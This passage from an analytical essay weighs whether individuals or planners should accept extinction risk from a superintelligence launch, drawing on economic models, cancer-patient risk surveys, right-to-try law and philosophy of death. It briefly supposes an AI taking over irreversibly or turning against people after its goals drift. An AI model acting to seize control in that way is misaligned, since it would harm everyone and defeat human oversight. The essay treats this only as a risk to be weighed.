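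7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

for each person now alive. Without AI, this comes to 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, it comes to 342, and the break-even risk is 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average, the future is worth 458 and the break-even risk jumps to 29%. Halving the death rate without any extra growth would have brought it to 26%.

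The table gives Jones's break-even risks, including those for a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite immediately.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones explains the jump by saying that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". With a yearly risk of extinction δ and a yearly risk of ordinary death m, a person's chance of living another T years is e^(−(δ+m)T). This chance depends only on the sum of the two risks, so medicine that lowers m directly offsets a rise in δ. Money can offset it only by making each year better, and if γ is 2 or more, extra money does little to improve a year for most people in rich countries.

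Although Jones writes about a planner, his figures also apply to a selfish individual. If there are no births, the planner's total is the sum of what each living person expects from their own life, discounted at 1%, so Bostrom's lifespans can go into the same formula. With 40 years of life expectancy before the launch and 1,400 after it, the break-even risk is 72% when γ is 2. Leaving out consumption gives 69%. On these assumptions, the personal case for accepting extinction risk is almost entirely about living longer, and enormous wealth adds little to it.

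Someone with nearly logarithmic utility would disagree, since infinite wealth alone would justify a 93% risk of extinction for them. Jones finds this unappealing, and much of economics assumes that γ is above 1.

### Waiting, and paying for safety

In Jones's model, the planner must launch now or never, though Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety improves. Tom Houlden (2024), in a forum post also called *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to let the planner pause first. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code, which had found the best pause among nearby options instead of the best overall. With the error corrected, he found that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

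Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in the earlier examples. In the case with a 29% break-even risk, Jones's planner would then do best to launch when the risk had fallen to about 5%, which would take about 17 years starting from 29%.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much spending on AI safety would be worthwhile if AI is coming anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per capita. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

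His formula for the share s of income to spend is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

where the value of remaining life is about 180 times yearly consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If it is only 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the best share is a little under 2% of GDP. His main calculation assumes that spending could eliminate half of the 1% risk, and that a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that. The best share is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. When he varied the assumptions at random, the average exceeded 8%, and most cases justified at least 1%. Spending nothing was best when the risk was low and the money did little to reduce it.

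These figures give no weight to future generations, so they apply to people who care only about themselves. Such a person would accept a 29% risk of extinction in exchange for more life, and would also pay a sixth of their income to remove part of a 1% risk, because they value life highly compared with consumption. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think governments can't rely on the longtermist argument, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

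### A limit below one per cent

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that an economy could only grow at full speed if such AI also made the decisions, because human managers and officials would otherwise slow it down. People would then have to give up control to get that growth, and the danger comes from this loss of control.

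In the main example of one economic model, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and risk aversion is 1.5. The planner should then accept a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%. The limit is 45% with logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2. If AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, the planner would accept it only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover with risk aversion of 1.5, or at least 42 years after with logarithmic utility. If the yearly danger kept rising as people grew richer, the planner would face a real trade-off only with risk aversion of about one or lower. Above that, the planner would practically never build the AI.

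The gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures is very large, and most of it comes from an assumption about how good life is now. Their published limits imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. This looks like average consumption in dollars, measured against a subsistence level of one dollar a year. With risk aversion of 1.5, life today is already within half a per cent of the best that any amount of wealth could make it, so hardly any extinction risk could be worth taking for more wealth.

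The same starting point makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or around $20 million, whereas Jones uses six years and $250,000. If the example used Jones's figure, the limit would be about 16%. The 0.28% should therefore carry little weight as an estimate of what people would accept, although the paper is right that the answer depends heavily on risk aversion.

Their limits also don't account for longer lives. They accept that the gamble would be more attractive if AI reduced mortality, but note that AI could equally well create new dangers, such as deadlier pathogens.

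### Can children make up for death?

Jones's models treat a 1% risk of dying and a 1% risk of extinction as equivalent. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, examine when this is correct. They suppose that in each period there is a probability m that a given person dies and a probability M that everyone does. A selfish person who expects to consume something next period should count it at

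(1 − M) × (1 − m)

of its value now, since either event would prevent them from enjoying it. For this person the two risks are interchangeable.

Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts the future less. If births replace deaths and the family stays the same size, the discount factor is just 1 − M. With a 1% yearly risk of death and a 0.1% risk of extinction, the selfish person discounts the future at about 1.1% a year and the family-minded one at 0.1%. Children insure a family against the death of any one member but not against the death of everyone. Growiec and Prettner also consider the point of view of a gene, for which the insurance is only partial because a child inherits half of each parent's genes.

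The paradox in Growiec and Prettner's title is that people who come to believe that extinction risk is high should become more impatient, and therefore less willing to invest in preventing extinction. This is less worrying than it sounds because, as they admit, the effect disappears if people believe that a particular measure would reduce the risk, and hardly anyone would pay for a measure they thought useless.

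The insurance argument weakens the personal case for parents more than the paradox does. Someone who saw their children's lives as a full replacement for their own would gain nothing from living longer and lose everything in an extinction, so only greater wealth or a better life could persuade them to take the risk. Most parents probably see their children's lives as a partial replacement. They would be sorry to die even if their children outlived them, but would find it much worse if their children died too.

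Jones's planner seems to contradict this. When Jones gave the far future much more weight, the break-even risk for infinite consumption and a halved death rate rose from 30% to 91%. He also argues that if the same number of people were born every year, a planner who didn't discount the future would accept a 50% extinction risk to double everyone's lifespan. But doubling lifespans would then also double the population. If people had fewer children and the population stayed the same size, longer lives would add nothing to the total, and the planner would accept no risk for them. The planner therefore accepts the 50% risk to have twice as many people alive, whereas the woman of forty wants to live longer herself.

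### Whose risk, and for how long?

A planner who uses the average American's value of life is choosing for people who value their lives very differently. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2, someone with half the average consumption would want to run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk of extinction, while someone with twice the average would never want to start it. The formula breaks down for the world's poorest people. It gives negative utility, meaning a life worse than death, to anyone living on less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, but many people live on less than that and don't regard their lives that way.

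Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, rather than a benevolent planner. They think these people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to this kind of risk. In their model, lower risk aversion can raise the limit on acceptable extinction risk from a fraction of one per cent to nearly 100%.

The models also differ on when the danger ends. In Jones's first model, the yearly risk stops when the planner switches the AI off, and people keep the wealth it has already produced. A one-off risk at launch makes sense if a superintelligence either turns against people immediately or never does. Growiec and Prettner think that a takeover would be irreversible and that a system could become dangerous decades after launch, for example because its goals changed as it improved itself.

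A continuing risk of extinction after launch would particularly weaken the personal case, because it would shorten the long life that makes the gamble attractive. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of young adults but left a 1% chance of extinction every year, life expectancy after a successful launch would be 93 years instead of 1,400, and the break-even risk for the launch would fall from 97% to 57%. A yearly risk of about 2.4% would cancel out the medical gains, leaving the average person no better off even if the launch itself were perfectly safe.

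## What do dying patients' choices show?

The economists use models to calculate what risks people should accept, based on what they pay for safety and how quickly extra money loses its value for them. Patients with a fatal disease who can choose a treatment that may harm them face a decision closer to the one Bostrom describes. If his comparison between superintelligence and heart surgery is good, their choices should show how much danger people accept when the alternative is certain death.

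Suppose the heart patient would live six months without the operation and 17.5 years if it succeeded. The longer life is 35 times the shorter one, just as 1,400 years is 35 times 40, so by Bostrom's formula the patient also breaks even at a 97% risk of dying in surgery.

### Harsh treatment for a small chance of cure

In *Attitudes to chemotherapy* (1990), Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues surveyed 100 patients with newly diagnosed tumours who were being assessed for chemotherapy at a London teaching hospital. They also surveyed 100 similar people without cancer, as well as cancer specialists, general practitioners and cancer nurses. They asked each group how much benefit would make chemotherapy worthwhile, both for a hypothetical course with severe side effects and for one with mild side effects. The table gives the median answers for the harsher course.

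| Benefit needed | Patients | People without cancer | Doctors and nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cure | 1% | 50% | 10–50% |
| Extra life | 12 months | 24–60 months | 12–24 months |
| Chance of relieving symptoms | 10% | 75% | 50–75% |

Among the patients, 53% chose a 1% chance of cure, the lowest answer on offer, compared with 19% of the people without cancer. Fifty patients answered again three months after starting treatment, and their views had not changed significantly, so living through the side effects doesn't seem to have put them off. But all the patients had agreed to come to a chemotherapy unit, so the sample would have missed anyone who had already decided against treatment.

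Accepting harsh treatment for a 1% chance of cure is less reckless than it looks. For someone with a year to live, a 1% chance of a cure that would add 19 years raises life expectancy by about ten weeks, and many people would put up with a course of chemotherapy for that. Oddly, the same patients wanted 12 extra months before they would accept the harsh treatment if it could only prolong their lives. A 1% chance of cure adds 12 months to life expectancy only if the cure brings another century of life. The patients may have treated 1% as a larger chance than it is, as people often do with small probabilities, or they may have valued a cure for more than the extra years, since it would also free them from the fear of dying.

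Other patients have been much less willing to accept chemotherapy. Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998), in *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, interviewed 81 patients about a hypothetical person with the disease who would live four months without treatment. Some would have accepted chemotherapy for one more week of life, while others would have refused it for two more years. If chemotherapy would add three months, only 22% preferred it to supportive care, which eases symptoms without attacking the cancer. Patients were also more cautious in a 1995 survey by Bremnes and colleagues, which *Assessing patients' needs and preferences in the management of advanced colorectal cancer* summarises. Women wanted a 50% chance of cure before they would accept harsh chemotherapy and men wanted 25%, although patients under forty would accept it for a 7%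 chance. The patients who refused it at any odds tended to be older.

The old patients' refusals are weak evidence that they would also refuse rejuvenation, so they do little to undermine Bostrom's claim that the old have the most to gain from an early launch. Curing one disease gives an old person fewer extra years than a young one, because something else will soon kill the old person. Rejuvenation would give both of them centuries.

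These surveys have a more serious limitation as evidence about extinction. The patients accepted treatment that was unlikely to work, but its failure usually meant some months of sickness, whereas a failed AI launch would kill them at once. The lung cancer patients in McNeil's study did face a risk of immediate death, and they were very reluctant to take it.

### Hopeful gambles

*How Cancer Patients Value Hope* (Lakdawalla, Romley and colleagues, 2012) tested attitudes to risk more directly by asking patients to choose between a "safe bet" and a "hopeful gamble" that offered the same average survival but a better chance of living much longer. The gamble was preferred by 77% of patients. According to Healio's *Survey* (2012), seven in ten in the melanoma group would give up two certain years of life for a 20% chance of at least 4.5 years. In the breast cancer group, 83% would give up 18 certain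 months for a 10% chance of four years or more.

Taken at face value, these answers mean that each added year is worth more than the one before, the opposite of what the Barcelona students' answers implied. The exponent in the power formula would then have to be above 1. An exponent of 1.2 would raise the break-even extinction risk from 97.1% to 98.6% without discounting, and from 44% to 50% with a 3% discount rate.

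There are two reasons to doubt that the patients were so fond of risk. The safe option meant certain death at 18 or 24 months, and many people would dread having a known date of death, whatever they thought about gambling. The gamble also put fairly little at risk. If the lucky fifth of the melanoma group lived exactly 4.5 years, the others would have to live about 16 months on average to bring the group's average to two years. Losing would then shorten their lives by less than eight months on average. The patients didn't have to stake all their remaining time, as the woman of forty would.

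Preferences also vary widely between patients, according to *How Much Is Hope Worth*, an article from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. Patients can seem willing to gamble on average even when many of them would refuse any gamble.

### Why people near death take more risk

The economists Tomas Philipson, Gary Becker, Dana Goldman and Kevin Murphy have an explanation for the boldness of dying patients, which is that money and caution are worth little to someone who is about to die. Money is useful to people only if they live to spend it, apart from what they want to leave to others. If S is a person's chance of surviving and V is what their life would be worth to them in dollars if they were healthy, they should be willing to pay roughly

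d × V / S

to raise their chance of surviving by a small amount d. With the American figure of $10 million for V, someone with only a 10% chance of surviving would pay about $1 million, if they had it, for one more percentage point. That is ten times as much as a healthy person would pay.

In *Patients Value Metastatic Cancer Therapy More Highly Than Is Typically Shown*, Seabury, Goldman and colleagues (2012) estimated from terminally ill patients' actual choices that they valued treatment for cancer that had spread at 23 times its cost, on average.

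For the same reason, dying patients have less to gain from caution. A 20% risk of dying in surgery shortens the life expectancy of the heart patient with six months left by about five weeks, and that of the 40-year-old woman by eight years. This explanation of why dying patients take risks also implies that healthy people should be much more careful, unless their possible gain is larger in proportion to the years they risk. Bostrom's proposed gain is, since the woman would gain 1,400 years and the heart patient 17.5. Whether she would then be as willing as the patient to take the risk depends on whether people care only about proportions, and none of these studies asked healthy people to risk decades for centuries.

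### Patients over eighty

Bostrom's evidence that many very old people want to go on living comes from *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998). The researchers interviewed 414 patients at four American teaching hospitals and asked how much time each would give up to be in excellent health. On average, the patients valued a year in their current state as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, yet 69% would give up at most a month of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* reported that 41% would not give up any time. Another 6% would have preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current state.

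This is good evidence against the idea that people have had enough of life by eighty. Patients still alive a year later were willing to give up even less time than before. Tsevat thought people adapt to illnesses they would once have considered unbearable, which may also partly explain why Slevin's patients accepted so much more than people without cancer did.

The study is much weaker evidence about gambling, because its question involved no risk and it excluded hospice patients and others who were terminally ill. If anything, it suggests that very old people are reluctant to give up the time they have, and that restored health would be worth less to them than Bostrom's examples assume. The average answer implies that a year in excellent health is about 1.2 times as good as a year in their present state, while his tables consider later lives that are twice or ten times as good. Superintelligence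 might improve their lives in other ways, but better health alone would not make life twice as good for most of these patients.

The researchers also asked the people who would make decisions for the patients, mostly husbands, wives and adult children, to predict the patients' answers. A fifth of them underestimated the value patients placed on their present lives by the equivalent of at least three months out of twelve. If close relatives misjudge an old person's wishes this badly, a government or a company could hardly assume it knew how much risk the old would want.

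### What patients believe about their chances

A patient's choice reveals their attitude to risk only if they know the odds. In medical ethics, the therapeutic misconception is the belief that a research trial is meant to treat the people in it, when its main purpose is to gain knowledge. People also use the term more loosely when patients overestimate their chance of benefit.

The problem is clearest in phase 1 cancer trials, whose main purpose is to find a safe dose of a new drug. Tumours shrink in only a minority of patients, very roughly 10% to 20%, and cures are rare. In *A study of motivations and expectations of patients seen in phase 1* clinics, researchers questioned patients before and after their first consultation. The share who understood that they would have to attend every week rose from 50% to 93%, so patients evidently took in information from the consultation. The share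 who wanted to join a trial rose from 72% to 84%. But of 300 patients asked afterwards whether the trial might cure their cancer, 14% said yes and 37% didn't know.

Patients taking standard treatment can be just as mistaken. Dana-Farber's *Advanced cancer patients overoptimistic about chemotherapy's ability to cure, study finds* describes a nationwide American study of people whose lung or colorectal cancer was too advanced for chemotherapy to cure. It found that 69% of the lung patients and 81% of the colorectal patients did not understand that chemotherapy was not at all likely to cure them. Education made no significant difference, according to I.M. Matters' *Majority of patients with newly diagnosed metastatic cancer think that chemotherapy may* (2012). Patients who gave their doctor a perfect score for communication had nearly twice the odds of being wrong as those who gave a score below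 80. Some doctors may have received high scores because they sounded hopeful.

Ignorance explains only some of the overestimates that dying patients make of their chance of cure. In *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients* (2022), 73% of patients with incurable cancer put their chance of cure above 50%, although most of their oncologists put it at zero. Yet only about 15% of the patients said that the main goal of their treatment was to cure them. A patient who thinks a cure is likely but names a different main goal may be expressing a hope in one answer and a belief in the other. In *Expectations concerning cancer treatment* (2024), 78% of patients with inoperable lung cancer also thought a cure more likely than not, compared with 21% of their oncologists.

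Many patients who accept harsh chemotherapy think their odds are good, so the number who accept it isn't evidence that people willingly take terrible odds. The surveys by Slevin and Lakdawalla avoid part of this problem by stating the odds, but patients who don't accept their own doctor's estimate may not take a questionnaire's figures literally either.

The same mistake would badly distort a decision about superintelligence. Someone who believes that survivors of the launch have a 70% chance of radical life extension would have a break-even extinction risk of 96%. If the true chance is 1%, their break-even risk should be 25%. An oncologist who has seen many similar cases can correct a cancer patient who is too hopeful, if the patient will listen, but nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence.

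### The right to try

Right-to-try laws let patients take drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet approved. *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*, an article from a non-profit that campaigns for longer lives, traces how these laws have widened. Montana passed a law for terminally ill patients in 2015. A 2018 federal law covered people with life-threatening conditions who had exhausted approved treatments and couldn't join a trial of the drug they wanted. These limits fit the economists' reasoning, since they let people with little to lose take unusual risks.

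Montana removed that limit in 2023 with SB 422, which opened experimental treatment to any patient. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, a lobby group, supported it along with others who want medicine to slow ageing. They then wanted clinics that could legally sell the treatments, and a second law, SB 535, allowed these in 2025. According to The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025), the state's House of Representatives first defeated the bill, then revived it and passed it by a single vote.

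Montana's *SB 535* (2025) normally requires a treatment to have completed a phase 1 trial. The patient must have considered the approved alternatives, obtained a recommendation from a health care provider and given informed consent after hearing the best and worst outcomes and a realistic description of the most likely one. The patient doesn't need to be ill, and the consent form can refer to the "desired health outcomes" of someone who has no disease. This matters to longevity advocates because regulators don't classify ageing as a disease.

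Niklas Anzinger, who runs an investment firm and a residential community with a gene therapy clinic in Honduras, founded the organisation that set up Montana's first review board for these treatments. Three of its five members are prominent in longevity research. One of them, the biologist Matt Kaeberlein, said he joined because the scheme offers a middle ground between today's slow approval process and unregulated clinics. The final rules took effect in summer 2026, and in September MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reported the first approval.

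Longevity advocates argue for these laws much as Bostrom argues against a long pause, saying that too much caution also kills people by keeping them from treatments that might have saved them. Critics reply that phase 1 trials show little about whether a drug works. Science-Based Medicine, a website that criticises unproven treatments, called Montana's law a horrible idea because it gives access to anyone who consents and can pay, including healthy people buying drugs pitched as preventing disease. Goodwin's *Could States Create Their Own Pathways to Access Experimental Treatments* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, says that nobody yet knows whether the FDA will act against treatments that Montana allows.

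The critics have the stronger argument about what buyers will understand. If most patients with advanced cancer overrate a standard treatment that their own doctor has explained, healthy people paying for an unproven one will probably overrate it too. But the clinics could eventually supply the evidence that cancer studies can't, because their customers may have decades left to lose and the review boards have to publish yearly summaries of what they reviewed and how much harm it did. Although these customers would be unusually rich and keen, their choices would still show more about the woman of forty than the choices of people with months to live.

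### Where the comparison with surgery breaks down

Bostrom is right that refusing the operation is not safe and that a patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon. But the heart patient and the average person should wait very different lengths of time.

If the risk of death is constant, a life expectancy of six months means a mortality hazard of 2 a year. If the risk of surgery falls by a tenth each year, the launch threshold formula implies that the heart patient should have the operation at once if its risk is below 92%, while the average person, with 40 years left, should wait until the risk is about 19%. If the risk fell by half each year, the thresholds would be 72% for the patient and 3.4% for the average person. When the choice is now or never, both break even at a risk of 97%. But the heart patient has almost no time to wait for safer surgery, and most people do. Comparing them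 to the heart patient therefore makes an early launch seem more urgent than it is for anyone but the very old and the very ill.

Doctors also learn from treatments that fail, whereas an AI launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Researchers usually begin a phase 1 trial by giving a few volunteers a low dose, and raise the dose only if the volunteers seem to tolerate it. What they learn from patients who do badly helps protect later ones, and in time doctors can tell a new patient the odds. AI developers could copy part of this process by releasing weaker systems first, but a much more capable system might behave differently.

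The patient in each of these studies was also deciding about their own life. Montana's law requires the patient, or their guardian, to consent before treatment, whereas a launch would put billions of people at risk without asking them. According to the review that summarises Bremnes's survey, patients with families are much more willing to accept harsh treatment for a small benefit, presumably because they want more time with the people they love. A patient who dies in surgery leaves their family alive, but the launch would put the family at risk as well.

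## Is extinction worse for you than an ordinary death?

Most of the calculations so far count only a person's own remaining years as the loss from a failed launch. The woman of forty loses 40 years whether the superintelligence kills only her or kills everyone. Many people feel that dying in an extinction would be much worse than an ordinary death. If they are right, she should accept less risk, but how much less depends on whether the extra loss is a loss to her.

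The best-known account of why death is bad supports the simple count. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in "Death" (1970) that death is a misfortune because it deprives people of the good things they would have had if they had lived. That is why Keats, who died in his twenties, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82. On this view, the loss depends on how long and how well someone would otherwise have lived, however many other people die the same day.

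On Nagel's account, an ordinary death can even be the greater loss. He suggested that if more life is always good, death deprives the old as well, though people rarely see it that way because nobody expects to live much past 82. Superintelligence could make a longer life a realistic possibility. A man who died of heart failure a month before a successful launch would then miss centuries of life, while a woman who died in a failed launch would miss the 40 years she would have had without it.

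### The people who die with you

In *The Afterlife*, his Tanner Lectures, Scheffler (2012) asked why most people hope that some of those they love will outlive them. Part of the answer is selfish, since whoever dies first escapes the grief of losing the others. Extinction would spare everyone that grief, yet hardly anyone would find this consoling. Scheffler explains that people care about what happens to those they love, not only about their own feelings. A mother who would rather die alone than with her children knows that she loses the same number of years either way, but she wants them to live.

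This is concern for others, even if they are very close. It also counts on both sides of the gamble, because the children would gain if the launch succeeded. Suppose the woman of forty has two children who can each expect 70 more years, and she values a year of their lives as much as a year of her own. The family would lose 180 years if the launch failed and get 4,200 if it succeeded. Her break-even risk is 95.7%, slightly below the 97.1% she would accept if she considered only herself.

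Her children affect the timing more. If the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for the family is about 12 years, when the risk is down to 14%. For the woman alone, the best wait is 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. Bostrom points out that concern for family can also favour an earlier launch, because younger people with ageing parents have a reason to want one.

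### Doomsday and the infertile world

Scheffler's main argument is about people we will never meet. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He thinks few people would be indifferent just because they wouldn't be there to see it, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher would have little reason to go on, because a cure may take generations and would mostly help future patients. People who build institutions, keep up traditions or write for later readers might feel much the same.

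The asteroid would also kill the people we love, so Scheffler turns to a case in which nobody dies early. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), no baby has been born for 25 years and humanity is dying out. Suicides increase, most people become apathetic, and even sex loses its appeal. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details, but he thinks it plausible that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, using "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after we die.

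He concludes from it that, in one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will die, and nobody treats that as a crisis, but the same deaths at the same ages would be a catastrophe if no one new were being born. One objection is that people in the infertile world are upset only because nobody will look after them in old age. He replies that they would still despair if robots could do it.

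The lectures became a book, *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), with replies by several philosophers. Harry Frankfurt asked whether the desire for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implies. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thought natural selection may simply have given us this desire. He also doubted that doomsday would make us indifferent to things we value for their own sake, such as music. Scheffler had already remarked that a desire can have an evolutionary origin and still be genuine. But this doesn't settle how strong the desire is, which is what matters for the gamble.

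Susan Wolf questioned whether an approaching doomsday would destroy our confidence in what we do. One of Scheffler's own examples supports her doubt. In the film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh, and hardly anybody gives up work because humanity will end eventually. Scheffler admits he has no real explanation for why a near end troubles us so much more than a distant one, except that we can't think sensibly about billions of years.

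Others have gone further than Wolf. Gray (2017) holds in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning might survive both of Scheffler's scenarios. Before Scheffler's lectures, Trisel (2004) argued in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts* that the significance of what people do doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts.

Seana Shiffrin asked whether we want to preserve the particular things we value or the practice of valuing itself. This question applies more directly to AI than to asteroids, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would still exist afterwards. If it valued things roughly as people do, some of what we want to preserve might continue. Scheffler thinks other kinds of person might offer some consolation for the loss of humanity, depending on what they were like and how their history was connected to ours. But he doubts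 we would find their survival as good as our own.

### Whose loss is it?

The people who despair in Scheffler's scenarios all know that the end is coming. In Bostrom's model, a failed launch kills everyone at once, so nobody lives through years of apathy afterwards. People could only be demoralised beforehand, if they knew that a launch was planned and thought it dangerous. That would make the years of waiting worse, which is a reason either to abandon superintelligence for good or to launch it without a long wait.

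A sudden extinction could still harm the forty-year-old woman if it made the life she had already lived less worthwhile. Scheffler thinks we tacitly believe that the value of many activities depends on whether humanity actually continues, not only on our confidence that it will. As evidence, he imagines a drug that would give people in a doomed world a false belief in the future. Before taking it, they would expect their work to seem important again, but they would also expect to be mistaken about that. If the woman had spent fifteen years on cancer research that extinction made pointless, those years might be worth less than they had seemed.

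This loss can't exceed what her past was worth. Even if extinction made all 40 of those years worthless, V (the extra loss from extinction, in years of one's own life) would be only 40, which leaves the break-even risk at 94%. For the man in his late eighties, V could be almost 90, but his break-even risk would still be about 94% because he has so few years left to lose.

The table shows the effect of different values of V. The third column applies a 3% discount rate to future years but leaves V unchanged. The last column assumes no discounting, an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year.

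| Extra loss from extinction (V) | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discounting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20 years | 96% | 27% | 9.5 years | 18% |
| 40 years | 94% | 20% | 9.6 years | 18% |
| 200 years | 85% | 6% | 10.7 years | 16% |
| 1,400 years | 49% | 1% | 17 years | 8% |

A self-interested V hardly matters to someone who counts every year equally, but a V of 40 more than halves the break-even risk for someone who discounts future years, because a long life is worth only 33 years to them. So Scheffler's argument could give an impatient person a strong selfish reason for caution, provided they also accept that extinction can retroactively spoil a life. *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston's review in Boston Review, makes this harder to accept. Johnston describes despair at doomsday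 as a response to another catastrophe, separate from one's own death and occurring after it.

A V of several hundred years can't come from self-interest alone, but someone who cares about humanity for its own sake could have one. To test for this, Scheffler asks whether you would rather die sooner and have humanity survive, or live longer as the only person on Earth. He says he would choose the first without hesitation. Most people would hate to be alone, so this doesn't prove much. Niko Kolodny, another of the philosophers who replied to him, suggested a better version in which you live to old age among other people and humanity dies out when you do.

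If the woman of forty would rather die today than let that happen, her V is at least 40. The choice is harder if she could expect 1,400 years of life before humanity died out with her. If she would still rather die today, her V is at least 1,400 and her break-even risk is at most 49%. Few people have considered such a choice, and it is much easier to say you would die today than to do it.

Scheffler's later argument also casts some doubt on the value of a much longer life. According to NYU Law's summary of his book *Death and the Afterlife*, he argues that personal immortality would undermine our values too, so we need both to die ourselves and to have others live on. This objection applies only in part to lives averaging 1,400 years, because they would still end.

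### What philosophers think extinction takes away

Philosophers who have asked why extinction is bad mostly look beyond the individual, but some of their reasons are personal. *On becoming extinct* (Lenman 2002) argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity dies out, since it will do so eventually. Scheffler reports that Lenman nevertheless sees good reasons for each generation to want successors, though other considerations can outweigh them. These are reasons for people now alive, so they could be included in the woman's V. If Lenman is right that they are limited, they would justify a modest V rather than an enormous one.

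In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and inflict psychological traumas. As a contractualist, she asks whether an act is justifiable to each person it affects, and she accepts only the last two reasons. Bostrom's model already includes the deaths. The traumas would be severe in a slow extinction like the one in James's novel and nearly absent in a sudden one. So on her account, a launch that killed everyone instantly would be wrong because it killed them, and the absence of later generations would add little.

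Johann Frick takes the opposite side in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), arguing that humanity is valuable in itself, which gives us a reason to preserve it even though never being born harms nobody. Many people think of a language or an animal species in the same way. Someone who agrees with Frick should have a larger V, but for humanity's sake rather than their own. Whether they may gamble with humanity at all is a separate moral question.

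### How bad do most people think extinction is?

The only direct evidence comes from surveys, which measure moral opinions. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then asked participants who chose that order whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Parfit thought the second difference was greater because only extinction would destroy humanity's future.

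Most participants disagreed with him. Of the 213 British people who answered the basic version, 23% thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater difference. The researchers suspected the rest were thinking mainly of the victims, so they gave other groups altered versions of the question.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
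| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Participants read a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors go on to a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who thought the step to complete extinction was the greater difference. The American result for infertility did not differ significantly from the basic version. In a third sample, of Oxford students, the share rose from 37% in the basic version to 77% when the future was very good.

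These answers put a rough limit on V. If each death counts equally, those who thought the first step was greater must think that losing humanity's future is less bad than the deaths of 60% of the people alive. The average person has 40 years left, so V is less than 24 years per person. With V at 24, the break-even risk without discounting is still above 95%. For the minority who thought the last step was greater, V could be almost anything.

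Responses to the altered versions show how unsettled these opinions are. A short reminder about the future doubled the share who thought extinction was uniquely bad, and anyone deciding about superintelligence would surely have the future in mind. The highest figures come from the version in which survivors have a wonderful future, which supporters of superintelligence also promise. These figures are most relevant to someone choosing between an early and a late launch, since a failed early launch might destroy the good future that a later one could have brought. If the alternative were never to launch, extinction would destroy a more ordinary future.

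Owen Clifton argues in an abstract published by Queen's University that the utilitarian view can't explain why losing a utopia seems terrible and losing a dystopia doesn't, since a large enough dystopia might contain more total happiness than a utopia.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Between 66% and 70% said it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died, none of which is about losing one's own remaining years.

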